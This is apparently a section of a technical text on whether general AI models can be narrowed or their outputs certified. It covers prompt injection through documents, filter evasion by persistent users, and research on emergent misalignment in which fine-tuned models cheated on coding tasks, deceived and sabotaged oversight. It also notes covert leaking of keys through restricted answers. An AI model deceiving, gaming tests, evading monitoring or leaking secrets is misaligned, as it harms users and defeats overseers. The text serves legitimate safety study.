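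## Whether a general model can be confined or its products checked

Reviewers and testers would have less to check if a general model could do only one thing. Developers often give a model a single job, but that does not make it narrow. The turbine-blade classifier is narrow because it can only answer "crack" or "no crack", whatever image it is given. A language model that a hospital uses only to summarise discharge letters can still write malware or recommend a drug dose if the right text reaches it.

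Those unused abilities can cause failures even if nobody attacks the hospital. A letter might quote a patient who asked how many tablets to take, and the model might answer the question instead of summarising the letter. An analyst listing the summariser's possible failures therefore has to consider anything it might write.

Some ways to narrow a general model control its inputs and outputs, which limits how it can be used. Others change its weights, which may limit what it can do.

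| Method | What it narrows | What a certifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Use, as long as the model follows them | How often it follows them in tests |
| Filters | Use | That every request passes through the filter, and how often the filter errs on a sample |
| Fine-tuning on one job | Habits, but seldom ability | Performance on the job, and behaviour elsewhere only where someone tests it |
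| Distillation or pruning | Sometimes ability | How the developer made the smaller model, and how fast it relearns what it lost |
| Removing training data | Ability that depends on those data | The rules for removal, and a comparison with a model trained on everything |
| A short list of permitted outputs | Use | The whole list, and the code that enforces it |

### Instructions and filters

A developer can instruct the model to do nothing but summarise, but a sentence hidden in a letter it is given to summarise can override that instruction. The developer can also add a filter, a separate program, often a small trained model, that blocks requests outside the job. A certifier can read the code that sends every request through the filter, but only testing can show how often the filter makes mistakes. Suppose it lets through 1 in 1,000 disguised requests. Someone who keeps trying has an even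 chance of getting one through within about 700 attempts, while an ordinary user might never do so.

These measures are weaker still when users have the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot makes Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking skills, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Even a perfect filter would not have been enough, because users can run a downloaded model without one. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) adds that the developer of such a model has less power to monitor its use or update its safeguards.

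### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on examples of one job. It can make the model much better at that job, but it can also change the model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, disappeared when the requests asked for insecure code for a security class.

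In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the experiment to bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and then gave it 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment, but training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though it gave the model no examples to copy.

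The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to find a likely mechanism for the misalignment. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A certifier could use such a feature as a warning sign, though its absence would not rule out other faults.

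A hospital that fine-tunes a summariser on careful work has little reason to worry about these results. The risk is that some of its examples contain errors nobody noticed, since the degree of misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers in the data. Wang and colleagues found weaker effects in more realistic settings. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they showed more deception and sabotage of oversight. Training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

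Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested and cites evidence that the scores change substantially when a different judge marks the same answers.

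Preventing the spread may also prevent the intended learning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that fine-tuning one model with 14 billion parameters drew on an existing pattern of activations. Blocking this pattern during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either. Developers of specialised tools could run into this problem without training on bad advice. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues) reports that training a model to stop refusing requests in one field, as the makers of a cybersecurity assistant might, can also cause broad misalignment.

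A certifier would like to predict how far such changes spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice in one field and tested them in others. If $p$ is the rate of unsafe answers in the training field and $q$ the rate in another field, the results roughly followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(q) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

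where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Each pair of fields had its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which were much the same across models and most training settings. What changed the slope was the choice of layers to train. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, $\beta$ was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If $\alpha$ were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would do so for 36% of do-it-yourself questions with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one.

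Developers can use this to choose a training method that limits the spread of unsafe advice. It doesn't work for every trait, because excessive flattery spread almost completely whichever layers were trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the line to predict the results of a model they had left out of the calculation, it typically explained about two thirds of the variation in unsafe advice. Someone also has to measure each pair of fields before making predictions, and nobody has a complete list of the fields in which people might use a general model.

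### Making a smaller model

Developers can try to move a single skill into a smaller network. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher" on examples of the task. In pruning, developers delete parts of the large network and retrain the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested both methods in *On the creation of narrow AI*, and also asked whether developers could skip the general model and train a narrow one directly.

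One experiment used an artificial task with strings of 64 bits. In the hard version, networks had to determine whether a particular set of 16 bits contained an odd number of ones. In four easier versions, they had to do the same for groups of four bits, which together made up the 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five versions, 27 learned the hard one within 2 billion examples, while none of the 40 trained only on the hard version did. This is probably because a network that can already answer for each group only has to combine four answers.

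Michaud and colleagues call this task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need broad training on text. But where real skills build on one another in this way, developers may have to train a broad model to get a narrow skill.

Pruning worked better than distillation. The researchers wanted small networks that could recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, and for a given network size, pruning a general digit classifier took fewer examples than distillation. They also pruned a language model with a billion parameters and retrained it on Python code. It did better than models of the same size that were distilled or trained from scratch on the same amount of data.

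However, when the researchers retrained the language model after pruning, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. The model's Python skill was apparently not confined to particular parts, so a certifier couldn't tell which skills it had lost from which parts were deleted. Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the pruned digit and language networks had lost their other abilities. They did test this in the bit-string networks, where some further training often partly restored a skill that pruning should have removed. Penalising unnecessary connections before pruning prevented this.

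In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that tests of a model's outputs can't establish whether an ability is gone. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs almost matched. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A network trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

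A certifier could therefore test for relearning by training the model on the missing subject and measuring how fast the ability returns. The certifier could also check the developer's records for whether a student model started from random weights, since such a model is less likely to have kept an ability that its training left out.

The starting weights can also affect whether a student model inherits a teacher's trait from unrelated data, an effect described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). For example, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those sequences may then favour cats too, most consistently if both models come from the same original. The effect is disputed, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that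 trains a small set of added weights. Where it does occur, a reviewer who read every training example would find nothing wrong.

### Removing dangerous material

Another approach is to keep a subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stricter filter, which used keywords, removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did no better than chance on one type of question about the missing subject. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, whereas a few hundred steps can undo most safeguards that developers add after training.

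The filtered models could still use the dangerous information when a passage in their input contained it. Combining such passages with further training defeated every safeguard the researchers tried. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and becomes more effective as models grow. It still recommends combining filtering with other safeguards.

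In October 2026 Moonshot applied a similar idea to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which the model received a short hint and the source code of software, such as the Linux kernel, that had a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts to write an attack that would make the software run any code the attacker chose. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal.

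Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older K3 had solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's rival open model 85.7%. Removing the material therefore doubled the model's failures but reduced its improvement over K3 by only about a sixth. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing what the best available models can do in cyberattacks, but it would not support a claim that the model can't hack.

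O'Brien and colleagues removed their subject from the training data before the model had learned anything. Moonshot trained K3 further, so whatever K3 already knew about hacking remained in the weights. A model also learns facts about pathogens mostly from texts about pathogens, whereas general programming skill helps it find flaws in software, and Moonshot deliberately kept that skill. Removing data probably works best for knowledge that comes from a recognisable set of documents. Comparing the model with and without the removal, as Moonshot did, is still good practice because it shows how much the removal achieved.

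### A short list of permitted outputs

A model's hidden abilities may not matter if it has no way to use them. Suppose an airline replaces its pump scorecard with a general model that reads mechanics' notes. Ordinary software accepts only "replace", "inspect" or "leave" as the model's answer and treats anything else as "inspect". Even if the model can write malware, none can get out. A certifier can read the few lines of code that enforce this restriction, and an analyst can list all six ways the system can give one answer when another is right.

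The most dependable way to narrow a model's use is to have readable code outside the model restrict its answers to a fixed list. One answer can then do no more harm than the worst answer on the list. But if leaving a failing pump in place could bring down an aircraft, that limit gives little protection, and testers have to measure how often the model makes this mistake. They can at least build an operational profile from the airline's past notes, which puts the model in much the same position as a narrow trained classifier.

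A short list of permitted answers also does not limit what a series of them can do. ACAS Xu has only five advisories, yet the networks in its early prototype could lead simulated aircraft into a collision by giving those advisories at the wrong moments. Repeated answers can also carry secret messages. Each choice among four answers carries up to two bits, so 64 choices could reveal a 128-bit encryption key to an accomplice who saw them. For most uses, the greater drawback is that the customer gives up nearly everything that made a general model attractive, such as its ability to write a discharge summary.

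### Approving the output instead of the tool

A certifier might be able to check what a model produces instead of approving the model itself. If the model writes heading-hold software, for example, the certifier can judge the finished program.

Aviation already treats many tools this way. A compiler could introduce an error when it turns source code into executable code, but developers do not normally need approval for it because they test the executable code. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification, an approval for its use on a particular project, only if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, defines five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

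| Level of the software | The tool could introduce an error | The tool could miss an error, and its result lets developers skip other work | The tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If developers installed a language model's Level A code without verifying it, the model would need TQL-1, which demands about as much rigour as Level A software. A large trained network cannot meet that standard. If they verify the code fully, the model needs no qualification, but any tool they use to verify the code may need it instead. A program that only checks code can miss errors but cannot introduce them, so even for Level A it needs no more than TQL-4. It can also be small, hand-written and readable.

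The exemption EASA suggested for AI tools in September 2026 follows the same principle and depends on people checking the output "fully and independently". The suggestion is advice to regulators and has no legal force.

Verifying a model's output fully and independently is demanding. A reviewer who reads one file in ten has not verified it fully. Verification may not be independent if the same model writes both the code and the tests. For example, if the model wrongly treats a 25-degree bank limit as applying only to right turns, it may write code that limits only right turns and tests that check only right turns. Every test would then pass despite the error.

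### A proof that a small program can check

The cleanest example comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The question had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below, they are

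$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

In larger tables both are sums of many such products, but the determinant subtracts half of them and the permanent adds them all. The minus signs make shortcuts possible. A table with 20 rows has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products, yet a computer can find the determinant with about 2,700 multiplications. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

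Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the ones before. To rely on the result, a mathematician has to read the theorem and its definitions, confirm that the proof adds no assumptions, and run the kernel. The mathematician does not have to follow the proof or know anything about the model that wrote it.

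All three premises hold for such a proof. Mathematicians wrote down the question decades before the models existed, the kernel checks every step, and the theorem covers tables of every size. Even a model trained to deceive could get a false proof accepted only by exploiting a mistake in the kernel, and a second checker written by other people would probably reject it.

### Software with a proof

Developers can treat software in a similar way. They write a formal specification, a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker verifies the proof. DO-333, another companion to DO-178C, already allows proofs to replace some tests. The main obstacle used to be the work of writing proofs. The proof for the seL4 kernel, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years.

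AI is reducing the work that proofs require. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues gave language models over 12,000 formal specifications, mostly for short functions, and asked for programs with proofs. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, and on 27% of those in Lean. Today's best models are far stronger, as the VP ≠ VNP proofs show. As proofs become easier to produce, most of the remaining human work is deciding what to prove.

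That work is harder for software than for mathematics because a program runs on a real machine. To find the shorter way to a selected heading, a model might write this formula:

$$e = \big((\psi_{ref} - \psi + 180) \bmod 360\big) - 180$$

If the aircraft is heading 350 degrees and the pilot selects 10, the inner sum is −160. For a mathematician, the remainder when −160 is divided by 360 is 200, which gives the correct turn of 20 degrees to the right. In the programming language C, the remainder is −160, so the program would turn the aircraft 340 degrees to the left. A proof using the mathematician's rule would succeed even though the program is faulty, while one using C's rule would fail and expose the fault.

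Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found mistakes of this general kind in 2017, when they examined three computer systems with formally verified parts. All 16 bugs they found came from false assumptions that the verified parts relied on, mostly about the unverified software around them.

A specification can also be too weak. A program that never banks the aircraft satisfies the requirement never to command more than 25 degrees of bank. Asking the model to write the specification doesn't solve this. In Verina, another set of tests from 2025, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification only about half the time. Newer models probably do better, but people would still have to judge whether the specification describes safe behaviour. MCAS, as Boeing specified it, pushed the nose down on one false sensor reading, so a proof that it met its specification would not have shown that it was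 safe.

Even so, a certifier is much better off with such a program than with a network. Reviewers can read it, trace it to its requirements and measure structural coverage, so they could find a rule that no requirement called for, even if the formal specification allowed it.

### Products that nobody can check in advance

This approach does not extend to perception. A language model could write the training script for a runway detector, and reviewers could approve every line. But running the script produces another set of weights, and reviewers still have no definition of a runway in pixels to check those weights against. Developers can limit the network to interpreting camera images and use checked code for the rest, including any run-time monitor, but they still have to assure the network by other means.

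When a task requires open-ended judgement, people can read the product but have no complete standard to check it against. A program could check that every medicine in a hospital letter appears in the summary with the same dose, but it could not reliably check whether the summary gives the most urgent problem enough emphasis. A doctor could, but only by reading the letter, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

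Checking also takes more work when each product is used only once. Developers verify heading-hold software once, and aircraft can then use it for millions of hours. A hospital that produces 2,000 summaries a day would need 100 hours of doctors' time daily to check them at three minutes each. There may be no time to check a camera's reading of a "no entry" sign, because the aircraft could pass the sign before anyone had compared the reading with the picture.
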